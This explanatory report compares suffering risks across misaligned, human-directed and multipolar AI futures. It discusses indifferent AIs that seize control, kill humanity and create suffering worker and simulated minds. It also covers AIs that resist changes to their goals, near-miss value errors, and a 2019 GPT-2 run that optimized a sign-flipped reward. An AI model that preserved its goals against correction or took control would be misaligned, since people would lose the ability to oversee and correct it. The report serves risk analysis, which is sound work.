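# Suffering risk in misaligned, human-directed and multipolar AI futures

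## What is being compared: three futures and two measures of risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The idea grew out of work on existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as threats that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently reduce its potential. An empty universe and a universe full of misery can both fit that definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues for distinguishing these outcomes, and traces the separate term to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik.

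Much of the writing on s-risks concerns artificial intelligence, for reasons DiGiovanni gives in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Advanced AI could make it possible to settle space and run enormous computations, and an AI that pursues a goal has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. The initial values might then stay in place for a very long time, a condition known as lock-in. So it matters whether control lies with an AI whose goals no human chose, with particular people whom AI obeys, or with several rivals, none of whom can dictate to the rest. Writers disagree about which of these is worst. Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has, but a good deal of it arises because people mean different things by "s-risk", "aligned" and "worse".

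### Where the threshold lies

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) use a fixed threshold, defining an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". To show that such amounts are possible, they cite estimates that one star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could colonise tens of millions of galaxies. With populations that large, severe suffering among a tiny fraction of minds is enough to meet the threshold. One in a billion of the minds around a single star would be 10¹⁶ minds, roughly a million times the number of people alive today.

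The Center on Long-Term Risk instead uses a relative threshold, requiring that the suffering be significant compared with expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, counting only suffering that someone could do something about.

An outcome can pass either threshold and fail the other. If all the suffering in Earth's history counts as one unit, a catastrophe that caused 1,000 units would easily pass the fixed threshold. But if expected future suffering is a billion units, the catastrophe would amount to only a millionth of that and fail the relative threshold. If humanity never leaves Earth and expected future suffering is only two units, a new cruel industry that added half a unit would fail the fixed threshold but pass the relative one, because it would make up a quarter of the expected total.

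Factory farming is the real case closest to the threshold for an s-risk. DiGiovanni thinks its rise plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, with about 70 billion land animals a year killed for meat by 2020. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, still excludes it because he requires an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book: Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, finds this too restrictive and would count any possible future with "substantial amounts of suffering". That definition includes factory farming but sets no clear threshold.

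Rozas has a better objection to using total suffering as a measure at all. If a galaxy contained enough wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, the total suffering would be astronomical, and Baumann's definition would make this future a serious s-risk. Sotala and Gloor avoid this problem by requiring the suffering to be "severe", but they then need to explain where severity begins.

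An s-risk need not be bad on balance, either. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. That is an s-risk, even though the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. Sotala and Gloor have separate names for the possibilities:

- An *astronomical suffering outcome* needs only a suffering fraction large enough to outweigh all of Earth's past suffering.
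- A *net suffering outcome* needs more lives dominated by suffering than by happiness at some point in time.
- A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* needs that imbalance to hold over everyone who will ever live.

A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with a much larger amount of happiness, but would reject a pan-generational one outright. Showing that a future contains an s-risk therefore doesn't settle whether that future is worth having.

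The fixed threshold is more convenient for comparing futures, because the relative one changes whenever someone revises an estimate of future suffering. If wars between AIs turned out to be far worse than people had thought, expected future suffering would rise, and other scenarios could stop being s-risks although nothing about them had changed.

S-risks also differ in their causes, and Baumann sorts them into three types. *Incidental* s-risks are side effects. For example, an AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations of minds to predict what others will do, and the simulated minds might suffer. *Agential* s-risks involve someone who causes suffering on purpose, as an end or as a means. The clearest example is a sadistic ruler with advanced technology. *Natural* s-risks arise without any agent's involvement, as would happen if wild animals suffered on many planets. But if people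 spread wildlife to other planets by terraforming them, the animals' suffering would be incidental, because it would be a side effect of what people did. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has seen any sign of life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

Every estimate in this field depends on whether digital minds (minds that run as computer programs) can suffer. DiGiovanni notes that the claim that they can is philosophically controversial. If they cannot, only biological creatures count towards the total.

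### Who steers, and how many

Sorting futures by who controls the AI requires a definition of alignment, and the usual definitions differ in a way that matters a great deal for suffering. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss likes them. The assistant is still aligned, because only the information is wrong. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment", and gave as the stereotypical failure an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

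Nothing in this definition requires the operator to want anything good. Christiano narrowed it on purpose, to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, shows how much lies on the far side of that gap. He goes through six things with which an AI might align:

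- a person's literal instructions
- the intentions behind them
- the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals
- the preferences the person would have if rational and informed
- the person's real interests
- moral values

The principal (the person whose wishes the AI carries out) may want to harm others. Better information wouldn't necessarily change that, because, as Gabriel says with Hume, a perfectly informed and rational person can still have cruel ends. He thinks an AI that served people's interests would be less likely to hurt others, but someone would still have to decide whose interests count, and whether to include animals and people not yet born. Moral values could set firmer limits on what the principal may demand, but someone would have to choose those values. A single human operator is the arrangement with the fewest checks on harmful wishes, and *The Challenge of Value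 Alignment* (2021) adds that alignment research has tended to assume it.

This report compares three futures. In a *misaligned-AI* future, an AI in control pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The paperclip maximizer is the stock example of an indifferent optimizer, a misaligned AI whose goals give suffering no weight either way. In a *human-directed* future, AI reliably does what particular people want, whatever that is. In a *multipolar* future, several actors, human or AI, hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite of multipolar is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

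The three futures can overlap. "Misaligned" and "human-directed" describe whose wishes steer the AI, while "multipolar" describes how many powers there are. Either kind of AI could exist in a world with one power or several, which gives four cases.

| | Human wishes steer the AI | Human wishes do not steer the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | A government, company or ruler with an obedient AI and no serious rival | A single misaligned AI, such as a paperclip maximizer, in control of everything |
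| **Several powers** | Rival states or companies, each with an AI that obeys it | Several misaligned AIs with different goals |

Both cells in the bottom row are multipolar. A world where some powers are obedient AIs and others are misaligned would span both. Near misses, in which an AI's goals are close to human values but differ in a way that causes great suffering, belong on the line between the columns. A world can also change cells, for instance if one of several rivals defeats the others and becomes a singleton.

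The left column also involves s-risks. DiGiovanni argues that alignment with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding them. It isn't sufficient because a malevolent principal could use an obedient AI to do terrible things, and because ordinary people might not care what happens to digital minds. It may not be necessary because developers who fail to fully align an AI might still keep it from acquiring the goals and habits that lead to the worst outcomes.

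Because the three futures overlap, someone could consistently give misaligned AI a 40% chance, human-directed AI a 40% chance and a multipolar world a 50% chance, even though these add up to 130%. Before adding the probabilities, one has to divide the possibilities so that each future falls into exactly one group. One workable division is a single misaligned power, a single human-directed power, a multipolar world of any make-up, and everything else, such as a future in which nobody ever builds very powerful AI.

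### How likely and how bad

"Risk" is also ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), its oldest quantitative sense is the probability of an unwanted event. Another sense, which entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines, is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. The choice between these senses can reverse the ranking of s-risks, though it makes little difference to the ranking of most everyday hazards.

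The probability of an s-risk, over all the groups of futures F, is

**P(s-risk) = Σ P(F) × P(s-risk | F)**

The sign Σ means "add up over every group", and the vertical bar means "given". Each term is the chance that a kind of future comes about, times the chance of an s-risk if it does. The matching sum for the amount of suffering S is

**E(S) = Σ P(F) × E(S | F)**

Here E(S | F) is the conditional expected suffering, which is the average amount of suffering if a future of kind F comes about. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) defines E(S) as an integral over all individual possible futures. The sum gives the same quantity but groups those futures by kind.

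The numbers in this example of two kinds of future, A and B, are invented. If A comes about, there is a 10% chance of an s-risk that causes 10 units of suffering. If B comes about, there is a 0.1% chance of one that causes 10,000 units. There is no other suffering in either future. An s-risk is a hundred times more likely in A, but the conditional expected suffering is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit in A and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units in B. Probability and expected suffering therefore rank the two futures in opposite orders, and no further fact about A and B would settle which is "riskier".

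The comparison so far leaves out how likely A and B are. Suppose A has a 50% chance of happening and B has a 2% chance. Then A contributes 0.5 units to total expected suffering and B contributes 0.2, although B would be ten times worse if it happened. B contributes more than A only if it is more than a tenth as likely as A. Two people can therefore agree on how bad each future would be and still disagree about which deserves more worry, because they assign the futures different probabilities.

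For someone who hopes to make one future likelier at the expense of another, it is the conditional figures that count. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A lowers total expected suffering by 0.01 × (10 − 1) = 0.09 units. The same move raises the probability of an s-risk by 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.001), about a tenth of a percentage point. One and the same action makes things better on one measure and worse on the other. (The calculation assumes that the action leaves A and B as they were inside, which real interventions may not do.)

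All of B's expected suffering comes from one outcome in a thousand. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* examines how far the real future resembles B in this respect, which remains an open question. It suggests treating future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and which values they hold. This gives a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of extreme cases, and a parameter σ sets the length of the tail. By the standard formula for lognormal shares, the worst 1% of outcomes account for about 9% of expected suffering if σ is 1, 37% if σ is 2 and 75% if σ is 3. The value of σ is unknown, but the essay finds some support for long tails in the record of wars, where a few conflicts account for much of the killing. It finds less in present-day suffering, where it is not clear that factory farming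 outweighs fishing, insect farming and other sources. It recommends that a significant share of effort, though not all of it, go to the worst cases.

Long tails also expose an old weakness of expected values, which is that avoiding a bad enough outcome outweighs every other concern, however improbable the outcome is. Rozas calls this the problem of fanaticism and criticizes Baumann's book for overlooking it, while admitting that nobody has a good alternative theory. One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, feels somewhat arbitrary. Baumann, as Rozas reports, puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or more. The chance of disaster in B is exactly one in a thousand, so a cut-off at one in five hundred would reduce B's expected suffering from 10 units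 to zero and make A the worse future on both measures.

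## Suffering as a side effect of an indifferent AI

If a paperclip maximizer took control of the Earth, it would probably kill every human and animal, and it would destroy any life on other planets as it mined them. Such an AI would therefore seem to end suffering, which Tomasik describes as the popular view of a rogue AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, first written in 2014. The view is correct for existing creatures, since factory farming, hunger, disease and predation would all stop. Almost everybody would call the loss of all life a catastrophe, but a lifeless universe contains no suffering, so it would not be an s-risk.

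Tomasik replies that the AI would also create minds, perhaps many more than it destroyed. His argument needs four premises:

1. The AI expands into space.
2. Expansion, and whatever the AI does with its territory, takes a vast amount of computation.
3. Some of that computation is sentient and suffers.
4. The AI has no reason to prevent the suffering.

An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to expand, because every star system contains material for more of them. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*, which EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as the conversion of large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. Tomasik himself finds the paperclip maximizer "almost certainly too simplistic", since a real AI might not be a unified agent with one precise goal. An AI with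 a jumble of modest goals might never leave the solar system, which would greatly reduce the most suffering it could cause.

Tomasik expects an expanding AI to need many kinds of robot assistants, virtual scientists to study physics and chemistry, and digital engineers to plan its colonies and keep the other systems under control. He argues that people overlook the systems that do automated work, which may have an inner life if the work is difficult enough.

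Sotala and Gloor argue that the AI might not care about suffering because humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a singleton, which has no rivals or partners whose feelings it would benefit from considering. Tomasik adds that an AI would not have gone through parenting, another source of human empathy.

Indifference alone doesn't imply much suffering, though. An AI that gives suffering no weight will cause as much or as little of it as the most efficient method involves. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by West (2017) that people who behave cruelly are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because it is cheap, and they would stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper, much as machinery reduced the demand for slaves. An indifferent AI could likewise abandon painful methods if more efficient, painless ones could be engineered.

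Even an AI that disliked suffering might accept it to save time. Sotala and Gloor consider a classical utilitarian AI that takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Spending a year designing colonisation robots that feel no pain would then mean losing about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives, so the AI might prefer to start at once with robots that do.

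### Workers and internal processes

In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that does one job, such as sorting a list. A suffering subroutine is a component of a larger system that can itself suffer. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, also by Tomasik, notes that people usually have in mind components "too simple to speak up for themselves", and that a system can do well while its parts do badly. He borrows a thought experiment in which the citizens of China use telephones to act out the workings of a single brain. The brain might be happy while the citizens running it are exhausted and miserable.

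Worker robots are the most obvious candidates for suffering in an AI's interstellar industry. A robot that builds a factory on an unfamiliar planet has to find its way around, avoid damage and change course when something goes wrong. Animals do this with the help of pain, fear and stress, and Tomasik thinks it plausible that a robot with similar algorithms would feel something similar. Sotala and Gloor argue that something like pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since it evolved in a wide variety of animals, and that a superintelligence designing workers might arrive at the same solution.

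The workers might not have pleasures to make up for their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's (1998) hypothesis that negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, such as flight, while positive ones encourage it to play, explore and build up skills and friendships. If the hypothesis is right, an AI that wanted to keep control and supplied its workers with everything they needed might have a use for their negative emotions but little for their positive ones.

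The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution can only modify what already exists, while an engineer can start again. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes human pain and pleasure as signals in an old learning system to which evolution later added deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why the most efficient possible decision-maker would have that structure, though they call their view on machine consciousness "just a guess". On the other side, Tomasik cites Alvarado and colleagues (2002), who think it unlikely that cognition and emotion can be separated in humans. But we can infer little from human brains about what a superintelligence could design from scratch.

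Sotala and Gloor also mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would steer by more and less pleasure and never suffer at all. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, lends this idea some support. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every minute it stays undamaged and −9 for every minute it is damaged. If its designer adds 10 to each reward, the robot receives 9 and 1 instead. The gap is still 8, so the robot has exactly as much reason to avoid damage. In general, adding a constant *c* to each of *n* rewards raises the total by *nc* whatever the robot does, and the best course of action stays the same. (This requires that the robot cannot change *n*. If it could switch itself off early, negative rewards would give it a reason to do so.)

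Good behaviour therefore doesn't require negative rewards. But as Tomasik points out on Reducing Suffering, the same fact means that the sign of a reward can't be what separates pleasure from pain, so nobody could tell from the rewards which robot suffers, if either does. Pearce's proposal also wouldn't do much good if the AI is indifferent, because it would have no reason to choose workers that don't feel pain over workers that do if both use the same resources and work equally well.

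Switching pain off for certain tasks might not help much either. Tomasik imagines a robot that has disabled its own physical pain and fear to fight better. If the robot cares about its mission, losing its head could still distress it because it would fail.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has a more general reason to expect little sentience. In her 2016 Nautilus article *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, she observes that humans need consciousness mainly for new tasks that demand attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road relies on nonconscious processing. A superintelligence would already be an expert at everything, so it might be more efficient without consciousness.

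Tomasik disagrees with some of the details but accepts the spirit of the argument, and he applies it to the factories. Building them on planets with different conditions would take adaptable minds, but once built, they might run best as a fixed process in which simple machines interact inflexibly, with few accidents and no hunger or predators. Nanotechnology might reduce production to a series of very simple steps and make factories unnecessary. In either case, most of what a paperclip maximizer did with matter could be mindless.

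Some work would remain unpredictable, so Tomasik expects the AI to keep a few intelligent supervisors at the factories and to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science, technology and preparations for an alien invasion. This would be a tiny share of the AI's activity, but on an interstellar scale it could be enough for an s-risk.

### How much simple processes count

The number of potential sufferers depends heavily on how simple a mind can be. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that even automated stock trading might count as somewhat conscious, and that agent-like components tend to appear wherever a system grows complex. Sotala and Gloor point out that if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, an AI would be less likely to produce it by accident. A component could also be conscious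 without suffering. The wiki of the forum LessWrong gives the example of a memory-allocation program that turns out to be a complete reflective agent. If such agents lacked any system of pleasure and pain, the AI might create and delete huge numbers of them without causing pain.

Tomasik doesn't think there is a sharp line between systems that suffer and systems that do not. He proposes to value a physical process P by listing the concepts C₁, C₂ and so on that might describe it, and weighting the value of each by how plausibly it applies:

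**value(P) = Σ value(Cᵢ) × plausibility(P, Cᵢ)**

He applies this to killing an enemy in a video game. Seriously frustrating someone's goals might have a value of −100, but a video-game character barely has goals, so the plausibility is very low. If it is one in a million, a figure invented for illustration, each killing has a value of −0.0001, which is easy to ignore. An AI that ran 10¹⁵ processes of this kind would reach a total of −10¹¹, as bad as seriously frustrating the goals of a billion people.

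Sums like this depend on how much weight simple subroutines deserve, and Tomasik says he is undecided about that. He recognizes that the same reasoning could extend to particles, since two electrons that repel each other could be said to show a preference for being further apart. Particles vastly outnumber subroutines, but they would exist whether or not an AI turned them into computers. If they accounted for most of the suffering in the universe, a paperclip maximizer would hardly change the total. The argument for a large s-risk from very simple processes therefore requires that a line of code can matter a little while an electron matters much less or not at all.

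### Simulated minds

An AI might also create minds to study them. Bostrom called the mistreatment of morally relevant computations *mind crime*. His definition includes suffering subroutines, but writers mostly use the term for simulations. In Bostrom's example, an AI creates simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, puts them through various situations to learn about psychology and sociology, and then destroys them.

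An AI that was still trying to outwit people would have many uses for such models. LessWrong's entry notes that even reading a toaster oven's instructions involves working out what their writer meant. Once the AI had killed everyone, it would have less need to predict humans, but it might still have reason to learn about aliens. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate where the "Great Filter" lies, meaning whatever step prevents most lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. The filter's location bears on how likely the AI would be to meet a rival.

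One faithful rerun of evolution would contain roughly as much animal suffering as Earth's entire past, so a thousand reruns would easily constitute an s-risk.

This assumes that a simulated animal can suffer. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom assumes that a computer would have experiences if it replicated a human brain's processes in enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron, and he describes this assumption as widely accepted. Schneider is less sure, because silicon and carbon differ chemically and the difference may matter for consciousness. Her efficiency argument is weaker here than it was against conscious workers. An AI can remove consciousness from its own thinking if it has no use for it, but a detailed model of a frightened animal has to reproduce whatever makes the animal behave as it does.

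Tomasik expects detailed simulations because of the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle of *computational irreducibility*, which holds that the only way to learn the future state of some systems is to work through every step. By contrast, an astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet on a simple orbit will be in a thousand years, without calculating its position on each day in between. A standard candidate for an irreducible system is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Although the rule is simple, nobody has found a shortcut for calculating the colour of the middle cell far in the future, or proved that none exists.

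If brains and ecosystems are computationally irreducible, an AI can predict exactly what they will do only by simulating them step by step, including whatever steps give rise to suffering. Otherwise, it can make the prediction without creating anything that feels.

Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to the precise outcome, but the AI may need only a rough distribution to answer a question such as how often life produces technology. Tomasik accepts that climate, geography and resources may largely determine how a civilisation develops, even if small events are unpredictable. He notes that ecologists already use very coarse models with reasonable success. The simplest of these represent the whole hare population as a single number, so they contain no individual hares that could suffer.

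Simulating fine detail also takes an enormous amount of computing power. According to Tomasik, simulating a planet down to its basic physics would seem to require a computer at least as large as the planet, so even an AI that owned billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds. If one in a thousand of those worlds had a history like Earth's, the simulations would still contain millions of times the suffering of Earth's past. But the computing requirement would give the AI a strong incentive to simplify its simulations.

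The amount of suffering removed by simplifying a simulation would depend on what the AI leaves out. Tomasik suggests that it might model most of a planet roughly and save the detail for what matters most, such as the cells of any organisms that appear. The AI would then reduce computation mainly on rocks, oceans and weather, and the animals would still have nervous systems. LessWrong's entry describes a different simplification, in which the AI never simulates one specific human and instead uses a probability distribution over the many ways a human might be. Such a model might still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. Efficient models would also let the AI consider more possibilities, perhaps many for each person it was predicting.

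Yudkowsky proposed a partial remedy called a *nonperson predicate*, a test that certifies some programs as definitely not persons and returns "don't know" for the rest. An AI that ran only certified programs would avoid mistreating simulated people. Protecting simulated animals would require a stricter test. According to LessWrong's entry, a good test will probably be very hard to find. An indifferent AI would also have no reason to use one.

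Sources differ on whether mind crime is an s-risk. An older entry on the Alignment Forum says large-scale mind crime is a risk of astronomical suffering. LessWrong's entry says it would not be an "astronomical disaster", although it could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedy to date. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. On LessWrong, "astronomical" refers to the loss of humanity's future among the stars, which people could still have after an AI had committed mind crime inside a single data centre. Sotala and Gloor's threshold concerns only the amount of suffering, so a disaster of the size LessWrong describes could well qualify as an s-risk. An indifferent AI with the resources of a galaxy could commit mind crime on a far larger scale than a data centre allows.

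### Experiments

Some questions may be easier to answer with real chemistry. Tomasik suggests that an AI interested in how life begins could build laboratories that reproduce the temperature, moisture and chemistry of various planets to see what appears. It might also collect samples and keep specimens for later study before wiping out life on Earth. Experiments on living animals seem unlikely to account for much of the total suffering, because they would need space, food and time, and digital subjects are easier to copy. Tomasik also worries about "explorations of mind-space", in which the AI creates unfamiliar kinds of minds to see how they work, without any equivalent of an anaesthetic.

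Unlike manufacturing, research has a natural limit. Once an AI has answered a question, it can send the answer to all its colonies, so a civilisation that fills a thousand galaxies needn't do a thousand times as much research as one that fills a single galaxy. The exception is a question that seems worth any amount of work. Tomasik imagines an AI that spends all its resources on studying physics in case there is a "button" that would satisfy its goal astronomically better than anything else. Most projects like this wouldn't cause suffering, but a few might involve astronomical numbers of painful simulations.

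### Goals that demand more or less computation

Paperclips are a fairly reassuring product in one respect, because a finished paperclip needs no further computation and may last a very long time before the AI has to replace it. Tomasik points out that most uncontrolled AIs would have other goals, and that some of these, such as valuing the activity of proving theorems, would require endless computation. He adds on the website Reducing Suffering that galaxies full of paperclip factories might contain fewer suffering subroutines than a utopia full of simulated people, whose brains are complicated systems with fairly intelligent parts.

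It also matters whether an AI is a *maximizer*, which tries to bring about as much of something as possible, or a *minimizer*, which tries to bring about as little as possible. Tomasik's example of a minimizer is an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer. It could reduce the number of cases to zero by destroying every organism that can get the disease, and more matter wouldn't help it do better than that, whereas a paperclip maximizer can always use more. The difference is greatest if advanced technology could change physics itself. A maximizer might then try to make the universe larger or longer-lasting, with more computation and more suffering in it, while a minimizer might try to shrink it. Tomasik concludes that a minimizer would be vastly preferable if people are going to lose control of an AI. He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers, and expects a sophisticated AI to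 have goals of both kinds.

The labels "minimizer" and "maximizer" can mislead, since minimizing a quantity is mathematically the same as maximizing its negative. The cancer minimizer is relatively safe because its goal has an end point, which it reaches by reducing the amount of something in the world. An AI that minimized its own uncertainty about alien life would also be a minimizer, but it could keep running simulations forever. Even the cancer minimizer might search the galaxy for organisms and keep watch in case new ones evolved, which would require ships and computers.

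An AI with no interest in suffering could still cause it on an astronomical scale, so human extinction does not guarantee an end to suffering. The argument doesn't establish how much suffering to expect, which depends on how much computation the AI runs, what share of it is sentient, how much of the sentient part suffers, and how heavily simple minds count. These factors multiply, so if two people disagree by a factor of a thousand on each of three of them, their totals can differ by a factor of a billion. Tomasik has put numbers on the separate sources of suffering, but he calls them made up and says his analysis has "huge error bars".

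## AI that is almost aligned

An indifferent AI causes suffering only as a by-product of pursuing its goals. An AI that represents human welfare in detail but gets part of it wrong could be much worse. Writers on s-risks call this a near miss. The term means nearly the opposite in workplace safety, where it refers to an incident that could easily have hurt someone but didn't.

Most possible goals ignore suffering, as DiGiovanni points out, so an AI whose training fails completely is unlikely to end up with the goal of increasing it. If the training almost succeeds, however, the AI's decisions depend partly on suffering, and a small error can change what the AI does about it. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik raises another concern, that an almost aligned AI might create huge numbers of creatures similar to those people sympathize with, because people want such creatures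 to exist. A paperclip maximizer would not have that reason to create them.

### Two ways to miss

In Tomasik's SignFlip thought experiment, an AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function V, which scores every possible future by how good it is according to human values. People tell the AI to maximize V, but a cosmic ray hits the computer and reverses a sign, so the AI minimizes V instead. Because V is accurate, the AI can work out what humans would consider the worst possible use of every galaxy within its reach, and it tries to bring that about.

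Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. He worries slightly more about human sign errors than about cosmic rays, and recalls getting physics problems right at college except for a minus sign. He also mentions a mistake from the 2016 US presidential election, when John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received a fake Google security warning. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, says he meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

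In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI pursues this goal with a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from conditions such as depression, anxiety and schizophrenia.

SignFlip would produce far more suffering than MisconfiguredMinds from the same resources, because the AI would design minds to suffer as much as possible and remove anything that relieved them. In MisconfiguredMinds, suffering is a defect in minds that the AI designed for another purpose. Some of those minds might have good days, which the AI would not try to prevent.

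But SignFlip requires an odd combination of success and failure: somebody has to capture all of V, which assumes that humanity has a single coherent utility function, and then reverse it without breaking anything else. MisconfiguredMinds requires only a mistaken idea of happiness, and people already disagree about what happiness is. Tomasik says only that MisconfiguredMinds is perhaps "slightly more realistic", and he considers both scenarios too simple.

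Both cases raise an awkward problem for people who want to spread concern for other creatures. If activists persuade humanity that insects matter, V will include the welfare of insects, and a reversed AI will torment astronomical numbers of them. In MisconfiguredMinds, the problem is that some minds are cheap. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows for the price of one human. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human would then find a universe of badly made cows worse than a universe of badly made humans. (Tomasik admits that this is a crude calculation, since the cost may depend on something other than neurons.)

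No moral theory is safest both when the AI's theory is reversed and in MisconfiguredMinds. Classical utilitarianism and negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, have the same worst possible world, so reversing either would be equally disastrous. A theory that counted only happiness would be safer to reverse, because its worst world is one without happiness. In MisconfiguredMinds, negative utilitarianism is the safest, because an AI that followed it wouldn't try to fill the universe with happy minds.

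### More alignment, more near misses

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and collects the most somewhere in between. If nobody did alignment research and the result was something like a paperclip maximizer, the risk of a near miss would be roughly zero, because nobody would have pointed the AI towards human values. Perfect alignment research would also reduce the risk to zero. The risk is highest between these extremes.

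The curve has this shape because a near miss requires both that an AI picks up human values and that something goes wrong with them. As an illustration, let *x* be the amount of alignment effort on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an AI picks up human values with probability *x*, and something then goes wrong with probability 1 − *x*. The probability of a near miss is then *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 at both ends and peaks at 25% when *x* is ½. The real curve could peak anywhere, and nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on. More research would increase near-miss risk to the left of the peak and reduce it to the right.

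The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, so it can't show whether alignment research is good or bad overall. Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses could probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

He also calculates when it is good for an AI to care about suffering. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe, and suppose the future will contain 10⁻⁶ M by default. An AI that opposes suffering can at best reduce this to zero, but if its goal is reversed, which happens with probability *p*, it creates M. Expected suffering is then *p*M with such an AI and 10⁻⁶ M without it, so the AI's opposition to suffering does more harm than good if *p* is greater than one in a million.

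The result depends almost entirely on the default of 10⁻⁶, which Tomasik introduces with the word "say". The break-even probability equals the default fraction. If the future will contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, opposition to suffering backfires only when a reversal is more likely than one in a thousand, and with a default of one in a trillion, the threshold drops to one in a trillion. Nobody has a good estimate of this fraction, partly because nobody knows how large M is.

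The calculation also assumes that the reversed AI achieves the maximum, M. If it achieved only 1% of M, the break-even probability would rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Even without a special effort to add concern for suffering, an AI would probably have some view about it. Ordinary human values include a strong dislike of pain, so reversing them would also be terrible.

The problem is much less serious for someone who wants more of something rare. Most futures contain few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so a paperclip enthusiast whose AI became a paperclip minimizer would lose almost nothing. Someone who wants less of something rare has little to gain and a vast amount to lose. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is still quite positive, at least among people who might do research on such questions. He is less sure about explicitly building it into an AI.

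### A reversed reward in 2019

Something like SignFlip has happened on a very small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Paid labelers looked at four possible continuations at a time and chose the best. Using about 5,000 of these comparisons, the researchers trained a reward model *r* to predict people's choices. They then trained GPT-2 to maximize

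**R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]**

Here *x* is the passage and *y* is the continuation. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write *y*, and π(y|x) is the probability that the new version would. The subtracted term, known as the KL penalty, discourages the new model from drifting too far from the original, and β sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a model can write strange text that happens to get a high reward from *r*. When the method worked, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

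OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while it was trained to be as negative as possible. Because the labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop future training runs, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt production.

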